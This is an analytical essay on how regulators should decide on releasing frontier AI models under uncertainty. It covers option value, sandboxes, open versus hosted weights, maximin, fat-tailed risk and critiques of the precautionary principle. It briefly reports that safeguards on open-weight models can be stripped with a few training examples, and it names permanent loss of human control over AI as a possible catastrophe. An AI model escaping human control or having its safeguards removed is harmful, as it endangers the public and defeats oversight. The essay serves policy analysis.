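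In the release case, suppose six months of further testing would settle whether the model is harmful. Waiting gives up the first $25 billion. If the model is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, the developer then releases it and society gets the other $25 billion. If it is harmful, the developer does not release it. In billions of dollars, waiting is worth 25(1 − *p*) and releasing now is worth 50 − 2,000*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is above 25/1,975, or about 1.27%.

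At a 3% chance of harm, waiting is worth $24.25 billion, releasing immediately has an expected loss of $10 billion, and refusing is worth $0. Permanent refusal is never the best option here, because a regulator who waits can still refuse in six months. At a 1% chance, releasing now is worth $30 billion and waiting is worth $24.75 billion, because the information gained by waiting still has value but less than the delay costs.

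Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this is the same mathematics investors use to value the right to postpone building a factory. The result requires that the decision-maker can postpone the decision and will learn something in the meantime, but not that anyone dislikes risk.

Most tests would only partly settle the question. At a 3% chance of harm, waiting six months to run new tests would be worth about $19 billion if the tests had *d′* = 3, but under $4 billion if they had *d′* = 1. A regulator who orders a delay should therefore ask which tests the developer will run and how well they distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

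### When learning is a poor reason to wait

The argument is less clear for harms that build up gradually. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a substance whose damage depends on how much people consume over two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn more about how toxic it is.

The prospect of learning more about a danger affects how much society should consume now in two opposite ways. Society can consume more now because it will adjust more efficiently once it knows the danger. But better information also makes the future more variable, since bad news could force sharp cutbacks, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues find that, for the kinds of risk they analyse, the second effect is larger only if people's *prudence*, the strength of their urge to save against an uncertain future, is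 more than twice their aversion to risk.

With the utility functions economists use most, the condition holds if relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In one simulation with a value of 0.5, the prospect of better information lowered optimal consumption in the first period from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when society could not remove the substance afterwards. With a value of 2, and when society could remove it, better information raised optimal consumption. Jones's model of AI growth uses log utility, which corresponds to a value of 1, where the two effects cancel.

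In a later article, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that the case for acting early because knowledge will improve has a weak economic basis once these other effects are included. Their conclusion does not undermine the release calculation, which concerns a single irreversible step and assumes that society is neutral towards risk. But it is a reason to be cautious about using the same argument to slow the gradual spread of AI through schools or offices.

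Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan points out that existing hazards continue while researchers learn. A model can also do harm before its release, as the cyberattacks of summer 2026 showed. If six months of testing carried a tenth of the risk of a full release, waiting would be worth 25 − 225*p* and would beat release only when *p* is above about 1.41%, instead of 1.27%. Gan also considers when to schedule a pause for safety research. A later pause can be better if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would soon be out of date, but it leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected.

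Some facts about a technology come to light only as more people use it, but a side effect may appear only after the technology has been in use for long enough, however many people use it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use a model with both kinds of learning to propose a cap on how fast a developer may scale up. Scaling up slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The developer may go more slowly than the cap if it has private reasons to. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's.

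The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and knows society's gains and losses in the good and bad cases. The second assumption is hard to meet for frontier AI.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited scale, for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision. According to a World Bank study that Kaivanto cites, a trial usually lasts six months. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term when it opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide.

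In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox limits the harm from failing to stop a faulty product, because only the people in the trial can be hurt. The regulator therefore need not ban the product at once. It can in effect wait, watching what happens while a small part of the market goes ahead. Meanwhile, both sides learn how serious errors would be at full scale, and the regulator gets better at telling harmful products from harmless ones.

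Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. Each device has a stated purpose, so the regulator can list most of the ways it might fail, such as missing a tumour or sending a healthy patient for surgery, and estimate the harm each would cause.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox. A company can use a successful sandbox trial as evidence that it complies with the Act.

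Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build those applications. Nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model, which include uses by criminals and careless customers, so nobody can work out the costs of a false alarm and a miss, which his model takes as inputs. Foundation models can also run on local computers and spread across borders, beyond the reach of whoever supervises the sandbox.

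This objection applies to ordinary cost-benefit analysis as well as to sandboxes. If nobody can estimate the cost of a miss for a general-purpose model, a real regulator could not know the $1,950 billion figure in the release case. Kaivanto accepts that a sandbox for foundation models might work on some other theoretical basis.

A limited trial could still be useful without a complete list of costs, because it caps the damage. If a trial with a few hundred vetted customers could cause at most $20 billion of harm, a 3% chance of harm would put its expected cost at no more than $0.6 billion. Such a trial might expose faults that ordinary customers run into. The harder problem is learning about misuse, because vetted customers are unlikely to include the people most likely to misuse the model. Containment is also uncertain for a model that can break into other computers, as the British cybersecurity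 tests with Claude Mythos 5 showed.

### Releasing the weights

Whether a regulator can learn from a release and then reverse it depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer can host the model on its own servers or publish the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can download and run it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over any copy that others have downloaded.

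Websites can remove a published model, which stops many casual users from finding it. But determined people can still get it from someone who saved a copy, and developers cannot make users install a corrected version (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples broke state-of-the-art methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to modify, but one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

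Suppose that in the release case the host could withdraw a harmful model in time to prevent half the damage. A hosted release would be worth about 50 − 1,000*p*, and waiting for conclusive tests would be better only if the chance of harm, *p*, were above about 2.56%. Nobody can withdraw a model with open weights, so its switch point stays at 1.27%. At a 2% chance of harm, the regulator should allow the hosted release but make the developer wait before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, similarly recommend treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones.

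Hosting a model first keeps both choices open, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back once published. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Open weights have benefits that hosted access cannot fully provide. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company, and people can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. If a regulator delays releasing the weights, these benefits are delayed too.

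The delay may also fail to hold back the most dangerous users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a world in which sophisticated attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities or find a foreign substitute. In the baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year without a release, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one. Publishing the weights would therefore give more new capability to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. It would give the most to opportunistic criminals, who could not have obtained a substitute on their own.

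Commey compares four policies, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, and does not conclude that developers should publish. Each policy comes out best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the ranges he allows for the unknown numbers. One policy gives selected defenders early access before a public release. This gives them a head start only if they put their protections in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders took six months on average to put protections in place, they would meet both conditions about 52% of the time with a six-month window, at his baseline rate for attackers finding a substitute.

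## Deciding when probabilities are unknown and the worst case is catastrophe

Every calculation so far has needed a figure for the chance of harm, or at least a range. Suppose nobody can defend either. The developer in the release case says 1%, a critic says 8%, and neither can give the regulator a good reason to prefer their figure. The regulator still has to allow the release, delay it or refuse it.

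### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know."

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives several reasons why a probability might be unknown. The event may be new or unrepeatable, it may arise from a system whose parts interact unpredictably, or it may depend on too many factors for anyone to identify in advance. All of these fit frontier AI reasonably well.

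Analysts who cannot choose a single figure may still agree that it lies between two limits, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Those limits can be enough to decide what to do. If everyone in the release case agreed that the chance of harm was between 2% and 6%, the regulator should wait six months for the safeguards, because waiting is the best option anywhere from 1.56% to 6.25%. Sunstein gives a similar example in which a technology, perhaps some use of AI, costs $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake anywhere in that range. But if the chance of harm in the release case could be anything from 0.5% to 8%, each of the regulator's three options is best somewhere in the range.

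An old principle treats all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the release case, if the analyst lists only "disaster" and "no disaster", each gets a 50% chance. Splitting disaster into a disastrous cyberattack and a disastrous biological attack raises the chance of disaster to two-thirds without any new evidence. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

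Another remedy is to assume that the future will resemble the past. Earlier inventions did not cause horrific harm, so people may expect that AI will not either. Keynes thought such habits were liable to collapse, because they work only while little changes.

### The probability implied by a choice

Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their decisions reveal one. In the release case, a regulator who allows the release acts as if the chance of harm were below 1.56%, one who waits acts as if it were between 1.56% and 6.25%, and one who refuses acts as if it were above 6.25%.

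This Bayesian argument helps catch inconsistency. A regulator who refuses one model and allows another with the same benefits and the same possible harm has implied that the first is more likely to cause that harm, and should be able to explain why.

Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but doubts that this solves the problem of unknown probabilities. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face situations where nobody knows the odds. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

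Sunstein seems right about what the regulator needs, because the implied probability is derived from the choice and so cannot justify it. Knowing that waiting would imply a probability above 1.56% does not help a regulator decide whether to wait.

### Maximin in the release case

Maximin doesn't use probabilities. The regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives the outcomes in billions of dollars.

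| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | −1,950 |
| Wait six months for safeguards that cut the risk by 80% | 25 | −1,975 |
| Wait six months for conclusive tests | 25 | 0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, waiting for conclusive tests ties with permanent refusal, since the regulator can still refuse a model that the tests show to be harmful. A natural way to break the tie is to compare the best outcomes, which favors waiting. So maximin does not always lead to a ban. But no developer has conclusive tests for a frontier model, and without them a regulator who followed maximin would never allow the release.

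The table also shows a serious flaw in maximin. With safeguards that remove 80% of the risk, the worst outcome is slightly worse than with immediate release, because the disaster can still happen and society has given up $25 billion in the meantime. If those were the only two options, a regulator following maximin would release the model without the safeguards. Maximin places no value on making a disaster less likely unless it becomes impossible, and hardly any safety measure achieves that.

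Maximin may not be the only rule with this flaw. The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that precautionary rules conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. Defenders of these rules replied that his proofs did not cover cases in which probabilities are unknown or values cannot be compared. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proofs to both kinds of case.

Another objection, from economists, is that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities to work with. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* helps to separate aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk. A regulator who cannot decide whether the probability of disaster is 0.5% or 8%, and acts on 8%, is averse to *ambiguity*. A regulator who is sure the probability is 1% but gives the disaster extra weight is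 averse to *risk*. Someone could reasonably be cautious in either way without going as far as maximin.

Sunstein thinks the regulator should ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what playing safe would give up. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another anywhere from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. Weighing the differences this way is a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works only if the regulator can estimate roughly how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just rank them.

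### Sunstein's exceptions

Sunstein is a leading critic of strong precautionary principles, but he has long defended narrower ones. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks, he wrote, "might well do best to follow maximin". He also allowed for extra care about irreversible harms and for margins of safety against some lesser risks.

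He developed the first two ideas in a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic". Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information should pay something to keep their options open, which is an application of option value. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of very large losses. That tendency is a reason to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly rather than replace it.

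In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argues that the rule is generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may still be worthwhile in expected value.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
- The probability distribution may have a "fat tail", so very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

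Under the first two conditions, a cost-benefit analysis could recommend the same precautions, so maximin adds nothing. The last two conditions are harder when removing the danger would be very expensive or would also mean giving up very large gains. Sunstein warns in particular about technologies that offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", which he describes as a possible mirror image of the worst case.

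His 2024 article briefly applies these ideas to AI. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. He thinks officials could use maximin to justify strong precautions, but says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics and climate change, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

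This conclusion is surprising because Sunstein is a critic of precaution. He does not say which AI measures would count as strong, or how much they could cost before he would change his mind. He describes the end of the article as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

### Gardiner's conditions and frontier AI

In a 2006 article that Sunstein quotes at length, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when maximin is reasonable. He imagines a choice between option A, which ends with either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might prefer A, but someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to choose it.

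Gardiner's core precautionary principle, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice, applies only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, face an outcome they cannot accept, and are dealing with a realistic threat. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were both good candidates for the principle.

Frontier AI probably meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, at least for the largest harms. The condition is met when decision-makers have good reason to put little trust in the estimates they have, even if they aren't completely ignorant. Expert estimates range from about 5% to 75%, and the experts disagree about method as well as evidence.

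Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, and so is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The $2 trillion harm in the release case is about 7% of one year's American GDP. A country could recover from that, and governments knowingly accept some risk of losses on that scale, for instance from war or a financial crisis, so a regulator worried only about the $2 trillion would have a weaker claim to use the principle.

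The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. A government that banned frontier AI permanently might give up cures for diseases and much longer lives, which most people care about. But a six-month delay in the release case costs $25 billion, or about $3 for each person in the world, and the developer can still release the model afterwards if the tests go well. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a temporary restriction much better than a permanent one, as long as people use the time to learn something and the benefits are not urgent.

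Sunstein objects that this condition risks making the principle trivial. If society can remove a potential catastrophe at almost no cost, nobody needs a special principle to see that it should. If the cost is high, the condition isn't met. This objection seems a little harsh, because there are cases in between. Gardiner thinks the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable, and some people would say the same about slowing down AI.

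As for realism, the cyberattacks of summer 2026 make a serious attack by or with a frontier model a credible threat, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level. The evidence for a risk of extinction is more indirect, consisting mostly of arguments about what more capable systems might do and the worries of many researchers who build AI.

The examples philosophers chose for maximin are a reason to be careful about using it. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops and Elster to nuclear power, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look "badly out of date". People who sincerely believed they faced an unacceptable outcome of unknown probability may have been wrong about the danger, the benefits or both. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture sensible precaution, and it offers a handful of practices from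 navigation as a better match for people's intuitions.

### Expected losses without a limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived a form of precaution from cost-benefit analysis. He showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

The argument starts with how fast probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. In a distribution with a *thin tail*, such as a bell curve, they fall so fast that an analyst can ignore everything beyond some point, while in one with a *fat tail* they fall slowly. Weitzman showed that limited data can turn a thin tail into a fat one. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an analyst who has to estimate its width must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks. That makes extreme outcomes more likely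 than under a single known bell curve, and no finite amount of data removes the problem entirely.

The other half of the argument is that money matters more to people who have less. Under a common assumption in economics (a relative risk aversion of 2), an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

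An analyst has to multiply each of these values by its probability and add the results. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each step adds only a tenth as much as the last, and the total is finite. But if each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely, each step adds ten times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. The analyst would then have to recommend giving up almost anything today for a little more protection in the worst cases.

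Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor, using a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. But the answer then depends on the floor. In the example with the fatter tail, lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes the total about ten times as large, and nobody has good grounds for choosing between the two floors.

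Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, but he thought climate change more critical, perhaps on "little more than raw intuition". He gave clearer reasons for worrying less about genetically modified crops and asteroids. Natural selection has already tried out countless combinations of genes, which makes a disaster from modified crops less plausible, and astronomers know a lot about asteroids' orbits and past collisions. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so by his reasoning it is now closer to climate change than to asteroids.

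William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in ten billion or vastly smaller, which real societies would not do. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which makes the expected loss finite. Limiting how much an extra dollar can be worth has the same effect, and with such a limit a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

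Nordhaus also argued that the total is infinite only if the tail is very fat. It stays finite if each further tenfold fall in output per person is more than 100 times less likely than the last. He looked at ten-year falls in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate for all the disasters in the sample implies a factor of about 17,000, well above 100. For falls of more than 70%, the factor is only about 230, and one standard error lower would be about 40. His evidence is therefore less reassuring for the largest disasters. It also comes from wars, revolutions and commodity shocks, none of which resembles what people fear from AI.

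His best point for a regulator is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not compare options. If no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. For example, refusing to approve one model reduces the risk of extinction only to the extent that nobody else soon releases something just as dangerous.

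Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer than their argument suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when to apply benefit-cost analysis. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) maintained that it was implausible for unlikely disasters to have little influence on the analysis, but he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to his particular mathematics.

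Those basic ideas hold even without the infinity. In the release case, if the harm is extinction, a chance of about one in 640,000 is enough to make refusal the best option. An analyst who ignored extreme outcomes because they were improbable would leave out most of what determines the best choice.

### When any possibility is enough

The same arithmetic is easy to abuse. If the size of a catastrophe can make up for any doubt about its probability, people can use imagined catastrophes to justify forbidding almost anything.

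The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 to the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. For example, a program that only reads chest X-rays might miss a tumour in a head of state, whose death might set off a succession crisis, which might end in nuclear war. Nobody can prove this is impossible, so a regulator who followed the principle would have to ban the X-ray program as well as the frontier model.

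Manson compared precautionary reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One reply to Pascal is that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, a precaution might cause a catastrophe, so critics say the precautionary principle forbids every option.

Sunstein also considers a society that faces a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with many lesser hazards that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend its whole budget on preventing the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that were almost certain.

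The usual solution is to set a threshold of plausibility, so that only credible threats count. Gardiner, for example, requires that the threat be realistic. American regulators use a similar *de minimis* criterion, which *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes as a widespread feature of US risk regulation.

But applying a threshold requires a judgment about probability. As Sunstein points out, a regulator who dismisses the X-ray story as unrealistic has judged it very improbable. And one who accepts a cyberattack as credible must have some evidence for it, such as test results or past incidents, and could express that evidence as a rough probability. The regulator therefore cannot claim to know nothing about the odds, but can still make the more modest claim that the evidence is good enough to show a threat is real, though too poor to support an expected-value calculation.

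It is also unclear how doubts about the evidence should count, but they probably have two effects. They weaken the case for expecting the particular harm that an analysis predicts, and they leave more room for outcomes that it missed, some of them worse. Suppose an analysis gives a 10% chance of a disastrous cyberattack, but reviewers think there is only a 20% chance that the analysis is sound. Multiplying the two gives 2%, which reflects only the first effect. If reviewers relied on that figure, the case for precaution would weaken as their trust in the analysis fell, even though a poor understanding of a danger is often a reason to be more careful.

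Any cutoff also creates a problem when risks accumulate. If a regulator ignored every chance of disaster below 0.1%, fifty releases with a 0.09% chance each would all pass, although together they would carry about a 4.4% chance of at least one disaster. A cutoff for frontier AI would therefore have to apply to a whole series of releases, or be low enough to account for their combined risk. Weitzman objects to cutoffs more generally because he sees no justification for setting a small, imprecise probability "precisely to 0".

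A low threshold still has some merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to cases where people ignored early warnings and suffered serious damage that timely action could have prevented. A regulator who waited for strong evidence would repeat those mistakes. But past warnings that proved right were usually based on some observation, such as sick workers or dead fish, rather than on mere possibility.

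### Is the probability of an AI catastrophe unknown?

The case for treating an AI catastrophe as Knightian uncertainty is that no method for estimating its probability is accepted by most experts. The systems also keep changing, so last year's evidence may not apply to this year's model. On this view, putting 1% into a formula makes a guess look more reliable than it is, and a regulator should admit this and look for a decision rule that does not require a probability.

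The opposing view is that pure uncertainty is rare, as Sunstein himself accepts. Regulators can usually rule out extreme probabilities and give a range. For AI, they can also build an estimate from its parts, as in the cost-benefit analysis. The estimate will be rough, but discarding it would mean ignoring the evidence behind it.

Both views are partly right, because they fit different harms. A large cyberattack is an extreme version of something that already happens, so even a wide range for its probability is useful. Extinction through loss of control has no precedent, and any range for its probability is so wide, and depends so heavily on disputed theory, that the probability is unknown for practical purposes.

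A regulator who has only a range for the probability of catastrophe can still decide by giving some weight to the most pessimistic figure and the rest to the most optimistic one, a rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In the release case, suppose the range is 0.5% to 8%. Releasing now is worth $40 billion at the optimistic end and −$110 billion at the pessimistic end. Waiting for safeguards is worth $23 billion and −$7 billion, and refusing is worth nothing at either end. Release is best if the pessimistic figure gets less than about 14% of the weight, waiting is best between about 14% and 77%, and refusal is best above that.

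Unlike maximin applied to the outcomes, this rule counts a lower chance of disaster as a benefit of the safeguards. It also lets people with quite different attitudes to danger agree on a decision.

A Bayesian would point out that the weights amount to probabilities. Putting 14% of the weight on the pessimistic end gives the same answer as assuming a chance of harm of about 1.56%, and 77% corresponds to about 6.25%. The arithmetic is correct, but the weight and the probability need different kinds of justification. A legislature can legitimately choose the weight, because it expresses how cautious a society wants to be when its experts disagree, but a vote cannot determine how likely a model is to cause a disaster.

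## Does precaution forbid every option?

A legislature that votes to be cautious still has to work out which option is the cautious one. Even refusing the model in the release case carries a risk, because the people who defend computer networks might have been safer with it. Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle starts from this difficulty. He argues that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

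### The paralysis argument

By the strong version, Sunstein means a rule that makes regulators act on any possible danger to people's health and safety or to the environment, however much that costs. The evidence can be speculative, as long as it passes a low threshold of scientific plausibility. His argument is roughly this:

1. The principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk of significant harm.
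2. Allowing the activity creates such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity also creates such a risk, and so does any measure in between.
4. Therefore the principle forbids allowing the activity, restricting it, and everything in between.

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) gives three reasons for the premise that restrictions create risks too. A restriction can take away benefits that would have saved lives, as when slow approval keeps a good medicine from patients. It can also push people towards a substitute that is dangerous too. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Finally, restrictions cost money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

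One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. In 2001 the US government was debating whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst-case estimate, keeping the old limit would cause more than 100 deaths a year. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried about places where natural arsenic reaches 700 parts per billion or more. The cost of treatment had forced some water companies there to close, and their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

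The expense might also kill people by making them poorer. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, so spending $200 million a year would cause between about 4 and 29 deaths a year. One of the most careful studies puts the figure at $15 million, which implies about 13 deaths a year. The new limit might therefore save more than 100 people and kill four, or save six and kill 29. Economists dispute whether regulatory spending has this effect, and Sunstein doesn't insist that it does. His argument requires only that the effect be plausible, because the strong principle sets the same standard for the evidence against arsenic.

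A regulator could decide by comparing the two sets of deaths. But under the strong principle, any possible harm is enough by itself to rule out the step that might cause it, so the regulator may neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

Sunstein argues that no country can be precautionary about everything, because guarding against one risk means accepting others. Europe, for example, has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

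The premise most open to challenge is that the principle applies to every step, including regulation. The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an "activity", and it is not obvious that a regulation counts as one. Sunstein has a good reason to include regulation, because a death from a contaminated well is as bad as a death from contaminated tap water. Still, a legislature could write a rule that covers companies' products but not its own regulations.

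### Five habits that hide the problem

If the principle forbids every option, it is strange that so many people think it tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that they see only some of the risks because of five habits of thought.

*Loss aversion* means that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same thing. In experiments, people who had received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not. People see a harm from a new technology as a loss and a cure that never arrives as a missed gain, so they give the harm more attention. They also worry more about unfamiliar risks than about familiar ones such as driving.

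Many people believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. For example, most people think natural chemicals are safer than man-made ones, although most toxicologists disagree. This habit is the least relevant to AI, but assuming that the world was safe before a new model arrived could have a similar effect.

Under the *availability heuristic*, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known men and women. When the men were more famous, people thought the list contained more men. Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and decline as memories fade. The Three Mile Island accident made many Americans afraid of nuclear power, but France, which depends heavily on nuclear power and had no such accident, stayed fairly calm.

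*Probability neglect* means focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment. When the experiment carried a 1% chance of a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1, and when the chance was 99%, it was $18. For a short, painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10. The probability made little difference when the outcome was frightening.

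*System neglect* means fixing one problem without noticing what the fix does to the rest of the system. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage a simulated region with problems such as poverty, sick cattle and a water shortage. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. They added cattle, which led to overgrazing, or drilled wells without considering the effects on energy and the environment. The few who succeeded tended to take small, reversible steps or to consider all the effects together.

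Parents in New York City demanded that asbestos be removed from the city's schools, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

These habits explain how people can overlook the risks of a precaution, but they don't show that any particular fear is exaggerated. They can also lead people to miss real dangers. People who haven't seen a flood recently are much less likely to insure against one, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic could easily make people too relaxed about AI. Sunstein accepts that people are often short-sighted and unrealistically optimistic, and that the principle sometimes helps by counteracting this. He also rejects the opposite rule, which relies on nature and society to absorb shocks, because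 not all systems are resilient.

### Raising the threshold

Most defenders of the principle try to repair it. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, concludes that neither incoherence nor harmful side effects are a reason to abandon it altogether.

Demanding better evidence of harm before the principle applies is not enough to stop it from forbidding every option, as the philosopher Daniel Steel shows in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If there is equally good evidence that the precaution would do harm, the principle still recommends both for and against it. In the arsenic case, a higher threshold might exclude the deaths from regulatory spending but not those from contaminated wells.

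Limiting the principle to very large harms works better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Lauren Hartzell-Nichols that covers only catastrophes, as Sunstein's own exceptions do. Suppose a rule in the release case covers only harms of $1 trillion or more. Releasing the model might cause $2 trillion of harm, while refusing it would cost $50 billion, so the rule forbids release and allows refusal. The regulator doesn't need to compare costs and benefits, although the lawmakers who chose $1 trillion probably did. The rule forbids both options only if refusal might also cause a catastrophe, and many opponents of an AI pause believe it might.

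### Favouring the status quo

Another approach applies the precautionary principle to new activities but not to existing ones. Some philosophers defend this by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. On this view, introducing a dangerous product is worse than failing to introduce a useful one.

Steel objects that a regulation is a government action. If the regulation harms people, the government has broken its duty not to harm, whereas protecting the public from a company's product falls under the weaker duty to help. The distinction therefore seems to favour not regulating the company.

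A better reason to be more cautious about new activities is that people have experience with the old ones. Sunstein agrees that caution makes sense when nobody can assign probabilities to a new risk, though he thinks people take such caution too far. Being stricter with new activities avoids comparing costs, but it can have perverse results. If a rule covered only new products, asbestos insulation could stay on sale while a safer substitute waited for approval.

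The status quo for frontier AI is also unclear. Powerful models are already in use and companies are building stronger ones, so a regulator who blocks one model does not preserve a world without powerful models.

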